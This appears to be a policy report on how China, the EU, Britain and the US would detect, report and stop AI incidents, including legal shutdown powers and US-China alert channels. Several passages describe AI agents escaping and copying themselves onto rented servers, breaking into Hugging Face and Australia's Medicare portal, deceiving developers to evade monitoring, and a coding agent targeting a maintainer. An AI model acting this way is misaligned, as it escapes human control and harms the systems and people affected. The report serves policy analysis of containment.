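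China's guidelines sort AI-service security incidents into ten types and four severity levels. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists three criteria for severity: the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses, and the harm to society. Some serious warning signs would score low on all three. For example, if an unreleased AI agent copied itself to an outside server and the developer deleted the copy an hour later, no customer would lose service and nobody would be hurt, but other developers would urgently need to know how the agent got out.

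Companies must report incidents of "Level 3 and above" immediately and can report the rest routinely. If TC260 numbers the levels as the national plan numbers its warnings, with level 1 as the most serious, only the lowest level escapes immediate reporting. Digital Policy Alert gives no deadline in hours. Zhang and colleagues report specific ones elsewhere:

| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
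| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

"Immediately" sets no fixed limit, so it is harder to say when a company is late, even though the word sounds stricter than any of these deadlines. Separate Chinese cybersecurity rules can still impose deadlines if an AI incident is also a cyberattack.

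Much of the guide concerns the content that AI services produce for the public. It advises companies to maintain keyword libraries for filtering forbidden content and to monitor users' inputs and the model's answers. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) describes the guide as a content control standard, although the guide also covers cyberattacks. A keyword filter would do little to stop an AI agent that breaks into a server without writing anything politically sensitive.

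### Which bodies have legal authority?

Several Chinese organisations work on AI safety, but few of them can give a company orders.

| Body | Role | Legal authority over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee and State Council | Direct the response to the most serious emergencies | Yes |
| CAC | Regulates public AI services and coordinates responses to cybersecurity emergencies | Yes |
| TC260 | Writes the framework, the incident guide and technical standards | No, unless regulators enforce its standards |
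| CNCERT | Issues warnings and helps respond to cyber incidents | None known |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents China abroad and brings companies together | None known |
| China AI Industry Alliance | Organises voluntary commitments and issues advice | None known |

The CAC's main legal tool is the set of rules for generative AI that it issued with six other government bodies in 2023. Under these rules, a company must register a public AI service and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Britain and the US federal government have no comparable requirement. But the assessment covers things such as socialist values, discrimination and reliability, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass.

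Article 2 of the 2023 rules also exempts companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer testing an unreleased agent would be exempt, even if the agent were as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Other laws, including those against hacking, would still apply.

China added AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with new wording on risk monitoring and security oversight. The change is mainly a policy signal, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The new wording appears in a chapter on what the state will support and creates no new duties for AI developers.

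The China AI Safety and Development Association is the closest thing China has to a national AI safety institute. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to such institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Geopolitechs expects a new international body, the WAIO, to replace it as China's main body for AI safety governance.

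In early 2026, the authorities showed they could react quickly to a new kind of AI. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. CNCERT warned that the agent might misinterpret instructions and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and the industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that caused problems.

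The state acted mostly as a customer in this case. It could tell its own offices to stop using a program that did nothing to avoid removal. The episode provides little evidence about whether the state could find copies of a hostile system hidden on rented servers.

### What do Chinese developers lack?

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, first argued in November 2025 that Chinese developers lack "frontier safety policies". In such a policy, a company names dangerous AI capabilities in advance, tests its models for them and commits to specific safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. For example, a company might promise to keep a model off the market if tests show it can help a novice make a biological weapon.

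Twelve companies worldwide had published such policies by December 2025. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, had promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish one, but none had. Some Western companies also broke the promise. In all, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a policy.

Chinese developers also publish few test results. Concordia AI surveyed 13 of them and found that only three had released the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills, but has not published the findings. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, promising to test models before release and throughout their use. The commitments include no threshold at which a company would have to stop.

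The paper mainly proposes using the existing registration system. The CAC would approve a model only if its developer had a frontier safety policy and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risks. The proposal has some precedent. In a February 2024 draft of its safety requirements for generative AI, TC260 told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons. The national standard of April 2025 instead covers 31 risks in areas such as content, discrimination and individual rights. The introduction to CSET's English translation, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, likewise refers to risks from training data and generated content.

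Developers could also draw on the risk management framework that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The voluntary framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Crossing one of its "yellow lines" calls for extra safeguards, and crossing a "red line" can stop a model's development or release.

Frontier safety policies work only for dangers that someone has thought to test for, and companies may set convenient thresholds or change them later. In February 2026, Anthropic, which published the first such policy, dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put the requirements into law. They also accept that the policies mainly help with the first two stages of emergency management, so a government would still need a way to contain an incident.

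### Is China ahead?

Some evidence supports the claim that China leads in emergency planning for AI. China's national plan mentions AI security, while Britain's National Risk Register has no entry for an AI emergency. TC260 published its incident guide 13 months before the American guidance. Chinese companies need approval before launching many public AI services, and the country's general emergency system has a clear chain of command.

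But these facts mostly concern what officials have written down and who would give the orders. Officials would need much more than that in an emergency. Suppose an unreleased AI agent at a company in Hangzhou copies itself to rented servers in three provinces.

The company first has to detect the problem. TC260's guide recommends monitoring the inputs and outputs of public services, but this agent has no public users. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should watch for signs of AI systems copying themselves, so China may not yet require this.

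The national plan then requires the company to act immediately and report honestly to local leaders. It bans officials from delaying, falsifying or suppressing reports. It also holds local leaders responsible for how they handle emergencies, which gives them a reason to play down bad news. Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations that look for failures without assigning blame, so that people have less to fear from telling the truth.

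China's command arrangements look strong here. The incident crosses provincial borders, so the central government could take over, and the CAC would coordinate if officials treated it as a cybersecurity emergency. The plan also lets officials requisition property where the law allows.

**Containment.** Officials would have to find every copy of an escaped AI and order its shutdown. A strong chain of command would help them give the orders quickly, but not identify which servers to shut down. Neither the published plan nor the known parts of the incident guide describe a method for finding them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, that proposes suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment in a catastrophe, as part of international cooperation. Those steps would come too late to contain copies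 that had already escaped.

China is therefore arguably ahead in fitting AI into a general emergency system, but no public evidence shows that it is ahead in detecting or containing a rogue AI system. Britain's AISI has at least published tests of self-replication and hacking skills, though even as a specialist tester it missed a problem for days in its own July 2026 incident.

### What outsiders cannot see

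China may have much better plans than it has published. The national plan refers to specialised and departmental plans, some of which could be secret. It also requires regular drills, but there is no known public account of a national exercise about loss of control. The army, the security services and the largest cloud companies may be able to trace AI systems with tools they have good reason not to discuss.

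The secrecy could equally hide weaknesses. Outsiders cannot check how thoroughly the CAC assesses models, how many incidents companies have reported under TC260's guide, or whether any report led to a change. They also cannot tell whether local officials have the staff for the AI security monitoring that the national plan calls for, or whether it is just one of their many duties.

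## What legal powers could a government use to stop an AI system?

The European Union has a legal power written for stopping a frontier AI model, which lets the European Commission require a developer to withdraw the model from the European market. Britain and the United States have no such power, so their leaders would have to use emergency laws written for wars, disasters and foreign threats. No known court ruling settles whether those laws cover AI.

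A government also has to learn of an incident and inspect the AI system before it can sensibly decide to stop it. A law can grant one of these powers without the others, and the new American state laws deal almost entirely with reporting.

| | Power to be told | Power to inspect | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents | The Commission can demand documents and test models | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |
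| Britain | No duty specific to AI | Police search warrants | Emergency regulations, untested on AI |
| US federal government | No duty specific to AI | Subpoenas and the Defense Production Act | Emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act, untested on AI |
| California and New York | SB 53; the RAISE Act from January 2027 | None in either law | Governors' emergency powers, untested on AI |

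### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

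The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
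- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

An escape that hurts nobody therefore counts only if the model deceived its developer. Such an escape could easily be an SI control incident under the October 2026 federal guidance, but reporting such incidents to the federal government is voluntary.

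New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four categories. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report incidents to that office within 72 hours. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start as soon as a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't yet concluded that one has.

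New York also requires each large developer to name three contacts, which would help officials reach someone quickly. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers must also report.

Both states require large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This could give officials some warning about unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. But three months is a long time when AI capabilities are growing quickly, and officials have to rely on the developer's own summary.

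### Does the EU's reporting duty apply yet?

The AI Act sets separate reporting duties for powerful general-purpose models and for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that this part of the Act has applied since August 2025.

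Article 73 covers high-risk systems and, as Mengesha and colleagues write, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028 but left the date for Article 73 unchanged. However, it also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 73 binds only "providers of high-risk AI systems", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* shows. Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect yet, though this reading of the two laws together is untested.

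Article 55 matters more for frontier AI. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This is broader than the American definitions. For example, a leak of medical records might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights even if nobody was hurt.

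Britain has no equivalent for AI developers. Cloud companies must report serious disruptions to their services within 72 hours, and organisations that lose personal data usually have the same deadline. In the United States, a 2022 law calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the duty depends on CISA's final rules. An AI developer whose agent attacks a hospital may therefore have no duty to report the attack, even though the hospital does.

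### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Months can pass before a government learns of an AI incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's AI gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Depending on when in August OpenAI found it, the breach went undiscovered for about 44 to 74 days, and the company took another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia.

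A reporting deadline could have shortened only the delay after discovery. A 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report by 3 September at the latest. OpenAI might have met California's 15-day deadline anyway.

The breach seems to fall outside both state laws. It caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count only if a model had deceived OpenAI in the way the laws describe. Nobody has tested this reading. Even if SB 53 did apply, OpenAI would have had to report to California rather than Australia. The law lets California's officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

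Data protection laws don't fill the gap well either, because they generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. In this case that organisation was the victim, and it can't report an intrusion it doesn't know about.

### Who can inspect a model?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and ask for technical access, including to the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

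The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. Officials can enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order the company to keep its data, which would help after an incident because AI behaviour is hard to reproduce.

Officials may carry out these inspections only at premises in the EU, but most frontier developers train their models in the United States. Officials also need a judge's approval where national law requires it. If a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate, the office has up to four months to say whether it will, although it can act sooner on its own initiative.

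British police can get a warrant to search a company's offices if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a serious enough offence, such as hacking. But hacking law requires intent, so if an AI agent broke into a computer and no human intended it to, there may have been no crime, and a judge might refuse the warrant. No known British case has tested this.

The US president has a broader option in the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rules. Section 705 lets officials demand information, take sworn testimony, and inspect records and premises when necessary to administer the Act. They would have to connect the inspection to national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Inspecting an AI laboratory to prevent a cyber disaster might therefore qualify, though this is untested too. Congress renews most of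 the Act for limited periods, so officials would also have to check that the power was in force. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would provide a clearer power to inspect models.

### How the EU could stop a model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can accept binding promises instead. The Commission is not publicly known to have ordered a withdrawal.

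The Commission enforces such an order with fines and can't disconnect a server. "Withdrawal" means taking the model off the European market, so a developer could comply fully and still run the model in Texas. Withdrawal would help if European customers were misusing the model, but it would do almost nothing if the model were attacking European hospitals from Texas.

The Act is even harder to apply to an unreleased model, because it exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The duties on models with systemic risk may still apply during development, but no case has established whether the Commission could stop an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

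When a company builds an AI system on its own model, the AI Office can order the system withdrawn or recalled, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until it complies. But the Digital Omnibus leaves several kinds of system, including those that run critical infrastructure, to national authorities. If a dangerous model controlled part of a power grid, the AI Office could act against the model's developer, but national authorities would decide whether to disconnect the grid software.

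### Britain's emergency powers

Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations with almost the same force as an Act of Parliament. They can do this only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or consist of war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to communications, health services or supplies of money, food, water or energy. Ministers must also need the regulations urgently because existing laws would be too slow or too weak.

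A swarm of AI agents that shut down payments and hospital records would probably meet this test. Ministers could then order a British data centre to switch off machines, require a cloud company to close an account, or have copies of a model's weights deleted, since the Act explicitly allows them to confiscate and destroy property. This reading of the Act is untested. Ministers did not use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new Act.

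The test is much harder to meet before any damage occurs. In the Take-Off scenario, the only public warning is a leaked memo about an AI system that may be hiding its goals. Ministers would have to argue that an emergency was "about to occur", while the developer said everything was working normally. The penalties are also light. The regulations can't create an offence carrying more than three months in prison, which might not deter a large foreign company.

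Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 gives ministers a narrower power to have the regulator Ofcom suspend a communications network or service to protect public safety or national security. This might isolate a data centre from the outside world, but everything else using the same connection would also go offline.

### American emergency powers

The president's main economic emergency power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. To use it, he must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest.

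The Act suits cases in which a foreign group runs a stolen model on American servers. In January 2021, Trump used it to let the Commerce Department restrict the accounts of foreign customers at American cloud companies, and the department proposed detailed rules three years later. The Act fits badly if an American company's own agent escapes onto American servers, because the threat and the property may have no foreign connection. In the earlier example of an unreleased model on 40 rented servers, officials would most need the power on the first day, but they would not yet know whether a foreign thief was involved and therefore whether they could use it.

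The Act also exempts "informational materials" such as films and publications. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A company could argue that a model's weights, which are a file of numbers, are informational materials too. No court is known to have ruled on this.

Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can make companies put government orders ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities where he considers this necessary for national defence. In theory, he could stop a dangerous model from running by reserving a data centre's entire capacity for the government. But Congress meant the Act to get things produced, and a company would probably argue in court that it doesn't cover an order to produce nothing.

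State governors also have emergency powers. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, according to the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank. These laws often let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. California's law matters most because several leading AI developers are headquartered there. To declare an emergency under that law, there must be "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril" within the state, and the law lists cyberterrorism as an example. The governor can commandeer property, but the state must pay for it.

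The table compares how far each law might reach. Every entry in the last three columns is untested.

| Law | Main test | A data centre | A model's weights | A cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act (Britain) | Threat of serious damage, with an urgent need for new rules | Probably, if in Britain | Probably, for copies in Britain | Probably, if the provider operates in Britain |
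| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US) | Extraordinary threat largely from abroad | Only with a foreign interest | Doubtful, because of the exception for information | Probably, for foreign customers |
| Defense Production Act (US) | Necessary for national defence | Possibly, by reserving its capacity | Doubtful | Possibly, by reserving the provider's capacity |
| California's emergency law | Disaster or extreme peril in the state | Possibly, with payment | Unclear | Possibly, if the servers are in California |

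In April 2021, the FBI used a warrant from a federal court in Texas to delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked computers without telling their owners first. Officials could ask for a similar warrant to remove copies of an AI system. They would have to show that a crime had probably been committed, so they could face the same question about intent as the British police. They would also need to know what to look for. The code in the 2021 case was small and easy to recognise, whereas an AI system could change or hide its files.

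### Proposals for a kill switch

A kill switch can mean a technical way to shut a system down or a legal power to order a shutdown. Each is of little use without the other, because a shutdown order achieves nothing if the model has no reliable off switch, and a company may decide not to use even an excellent switch if no one can order it to.

In 2024, California came close to requiring developers of the largest AI models to have the technical means to shut down training and every copy under their control. The bill, SB 1047, would also have required them to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them.

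Legislators returned to the idea in 2025, when a California State Assembly committee discussed amendments to SB 53 that referred to the "technical ability to shut down a model". The final law has no such requirement. Large developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they can decide whether their response includes an off switch.

### The case for passing laws in advance

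The main argument for a dedicated power is that it would save time. Without one, government lawyers could spend the first day of an emergency arguing over whether a model is "informational material" or whether an order to stop counts as production. Legislators could settle these questions beforehand.

Mengesha and colleagues add that reporting laws rely on the government being able to act on the reports. Someone has to work out which system is responsible, contain it and repair the damage. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to review the reports it receives, but gives it no power to order a company to act on them. Mengesha and colleagues want states to know, well before a dangerous threshold is reached, "who will act, and with what authority, resources, and expertise".

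A clear law would also protect companies that want to help. A cloud company that disconnects a customer at an official's informal request could be sued if the official was wrong. A lawful order would give the company a defence and let the customer challenge the decision in court or claim compensation. If officials can't issue such orders, they may rely on private pressure, which the public can't see and judges can't easily review.

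The strongest objection to a shutdown power is that a government could abuse it. An official could use it to switch off a rival's product or a news service that runs on AI. Abuse is especially concerning because AI could itself concentrate power, and a government might shut down every advanced system except its own.

### The case for strict limits

In October 2026, the Cato Institute argued that states should restrict emergency powers over AI before anyone has a chance to misuse them. Its essay accepts that an AI emergency could happen and could justify such powers. But fear of AI is widespread: in one poll, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely. Governors might therefore declare an emergency before there was one. The essay proposes three kinds of limit:

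- **An objective trigger.** A governor would need verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, and neither would a company's internal warning that no outsider had examined.
- **Approval by the legislature.** A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless legislators voted for it.
- **Limits on time and scope.** Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking over property.

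Cato draws on the Covid-19 pandemic, during which Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Cato argues that imposing these limits after governors had already used their powers made the reforms needlessly partisan.

Britain already has similar time limits. Emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers can still act on the first day, so approval deadlines do little to slow a response.

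The trigger, a finding by an independent body, is more difficult. Cato says that none of its reforms would prevent a governor from responding in the first hours, but that is true only if the body can reach a finding within hours. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion took six days at OpenAI, even though the company cooperated. A state that adopted this trigger would need experts on call with access to developers' records, or a rule that let the governor act for a day or two while the experts worked.

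If a data centre's owner refused to shut it down, a government without the power to take over property could also lack its most useful tool. Legislators could instead allow a narrower order to disconnect named machines for 48 hours and preserve the evidence. This would respect Cato's concern about sweeping powers, because the owner would keep the property and a court could review the order before anyone renewed it.

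### Open models and foreign servers

A government cannot use domestic law to stop every copy of an open-weight model. After a release, people can store copies on their own computers, and the developer cannot switch those off. A government could order websites to remove the files, which would slow new downloads. But if 10,000 people had a copy and officials deleted 99% of them, 100 would remain, and anyone who had one could publish it again. The power to stop a closed model therefore mainly gives a government more time, perhaps only the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills.

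Mengesha and colleagues note that a government can cut off computing power more easily when the computers are in its own territory. The United States can also put pressure on the headquarters of American cloud companies that run data centres around the world, but a company could face conflicting orders if the host country wanted the machines to stay on. Britain can order the shutdown of a data centre in Slough, but it has to request the shutdown of one in Virginia or Singapore. Formal requests for legal help between countries often take months, and an AI system that can copy itself may need only minutes to move to a country that has not yet received a request.

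## How would governments warn each other in an AI crisis?

Governments have few ways to warn each other about a dangerous AI incident. The most important is a channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026, but neither country has said publicly which incidents would call for a warning or who would receive it.

### Why a national plan is not enough

In a hypothetical case, an American developer loses track of an AI agent during a test. The agent rents servers in Singapore under a false name and uses them to break into a hospital network in Guangzhou. The developer notices that some logs are missing, the hosting company sees a customer who pays on time, and the hospital sees a cyberattack from Singapore, so none of them knows enough to recognise an escaped agent. If Chinese investigators later trace the software to an American laboratory, they may conclude that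 the US government ordered the attack.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, explain why one government may be unable to handle an AI incident alone. It may see only part of what is happening, and it may have no authority over the servers or the developer. The incident may also develop faster than governments can coordinate. Even a serious incident remains a domestic matter if one country can observe, explain and contain it.

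Research has found that one manipulated image could compromise up to a million AI agents, because each affected agent passed it on to others. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, it would pass a million after 20 steps (2^20 is about 1.05 million). At one step a minute, that would take 20 minutes, while governments need hours or days to coordinate. A warning between governments would therefore arrive too late, and containment would depend on automatic circuit breakers.

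Existing arrangements cover parts of the problem. EU cybersecurity rules require cross-border notification when an incident affects two or more member states, but they were not written for AI and do not bind countries outside the EU. The promises made at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits are voluntary and set no thresholds for action.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The White House announced the channel on 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, and China's State Council published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both governments describe a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the State Council calls it the China-U.S.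 AI Dialogue. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the State Council said "in November 2026".

The two names are unlikely to cause much confusion, but the two governments could easily disagree about what counts as an incident. American guidance focuses on agents that act without instructions, while Chinese guidance focuses largely on the content that AI services produce. An American official might expect calls about escaped agents, while a Chinese official might also want to report large numbers of forged videos.

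President Trump has sent mixed signals about how far he wants to cooperate. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he agreed to the alert system at the September summit but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he does not want to share the US technological lead with China. A warning channel is compatible with both concerns, since a country can report an accident without slowing its AI development or handing over a model. Joint rules on AI development would be much harder to reconcile with them.

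At a dinner in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. He expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of the technology, but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. In the account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), Xie promised to carry out the leaders' agreements and expand cooperation in technology and other fields, but only Bessent gave details about AI.

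The talks were still due a week later, on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. No known public account confirms that the November talks took place or that the channel is operating.

The experts VOA interviewed expect different triggers. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the Guangzhou case, Triolo's trigger would apply as soon as the agent entered the network,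 while Chan's would apply only once the hospital stopped working. A breach like that of Australia's Medicare portal would probably meet only Triolo's.

Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. The US federal government has no such system, so its officials could have no incidents to pass on even if the channel were always staffed.

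### The network of AI institutes

The institutes that test frontier AI could also warn each other. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members work on testing methods, and no known public document gives the network a role in an emergency. China is not a member, so in the Guangzhou case the American and Singaporean institutes could share information through the network but could not use it to reach a Chinese counterpart.

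*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British think tank Chatham House, proposes giving the institutes formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. The network would host rapid-response teams, much as the World Health Organization brings together doctors from several countries during an outbreak. The teams would help diagnose the threat, limit the damage and coordinate the response. The institutes are a sensible starting point because they already test models together and have agreements with developers.

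The study suggests starting with allies that already share intelligence, such as the Five Eyes countries. They could exchange sensitive findings more easily than a worldwide group could. But a team of allies would have no access to Chinese developers or servers, and Chinese officials might not trust its conclusions.

### Criteria for raising the alarm

Gomez and colleagues propose a common test that any country could use to decide whether an incident needs an international response. Officials work through eight criteria in order and reach one of three outcomes: escalating the incident to mobilise other countries, sending an alert that offers information or support, or taking no international action.

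| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help cause the incident? | Stop if it clearly did not; if unsure, continue and investigate |
| 2. Scope | Is the field excluded? | No field is excluded, including the military |
| 3. Immediate danger | Does it meet one of three emergency conditions? | Escalate at once |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with recent incidents? | Assess them together |
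| 5. Severity | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | Escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has it harmed two or more countries, or does containing it require action abroad? | Escalate |
| 7. Permanence | Does permanent harm affect other countries? | Escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Has it revealed a danger that others may share? | Alert |

The three emergency conditions in the third criterion do not require any confirmed harm:

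- An AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone or something has copied out the weights of a model that could greatly help people cause harm, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down the system.

The model for this is the WHO's list of diseases, including smallpox and SARS, that countries must always report, however few people are ill. California's SB 53 mostly counts an incident only if it has caused injury or damage. A developer may detect that its model weights have been stolen but cannot see what the thief does with them, so a rule that requires confirmed harm can leave the theft unreported.

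The fourth criterion covers incidents that look minor individually. Officials group incidents with the same technical cause, such as a shared model, if they occur within about 30 days of each other. The window is about 60 days for similar uses of AI and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, because these links take longer to notice. A single developer can usually spot only a shared technical cause, so somebody would have to collect reports from all developers.

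Gomez and colleagues measure permanent harm with a number *D*, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Officials estimate it for four stages in turn: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical condition, and repairing the damage to society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for that stage and both later ones. Since nobody knows the true value on the first day, officials start from the worst value that fits the first reports. For example, if an agent had altered patient records and nobody had checked the backups, they would assume the originals were lost until somebody found otherwise.

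In the Guangzhou case, the response depends mainly on whether the developer can stop its agent. If the developer cannot confirm that it can, the incident escalates immediately under the third criterion. If it can confirm this, but the agent is still spreading and someone in Singapore has to switch off the servers, the incident escalates under the sixth. If the developer has already stopped the agent and the hospital suffered only a brief, repairable disruption, an alert would probably be enough.

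Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten documented incidents. Under the test, five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no action. The five included a cyber-espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group that used Anthropic's Claude Code. One of the alerts concerned a coding agent that had researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer after he rejected its work. Because the incidents were hand-picked, the proportions are of little use for estimating how often governments would have to escalate. Gomez and colleagues also accept that other assessors might judge some of the incidents differently.

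The sixth criterion looks too sensitive. Taken literally, it escalates any confirmed harm in two countries, even one too minor to meet the severity threshold. A faulty chatbot that gave a few French and German customers the wrong refund could qualify. Adding a minimum level of severity would fix this.

The paper also leaves open which institution would apply the test and which would receive the alarm. AI developers can see most incidents first, but they have the least incentive to report them. Developers also miss some incidents. Their systems showed no sign of a Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites that planted propaganda for AI models to learn from, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found.

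### Lessons from finance, WannaCry and Covid

Wilkinson and colleagues assume that the United States and China will not accept binding international rules on AI until a crisis forces them to. They examined three past crises and found that governments coordinated best when they already had institutions, experts and monitoring in place.

| Crisis | What governments could build on | International result |
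|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | The Financial Stability Board and new rules on bank capital |
| WannaCry attack, 2017 | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre and informal contacts with companies | Few new arrangements, but clearer norms against attacking hospitals |
| Covid-19 | A WHO without enforcement powers | A pandemic agreement that leaves key commitments non-binding |

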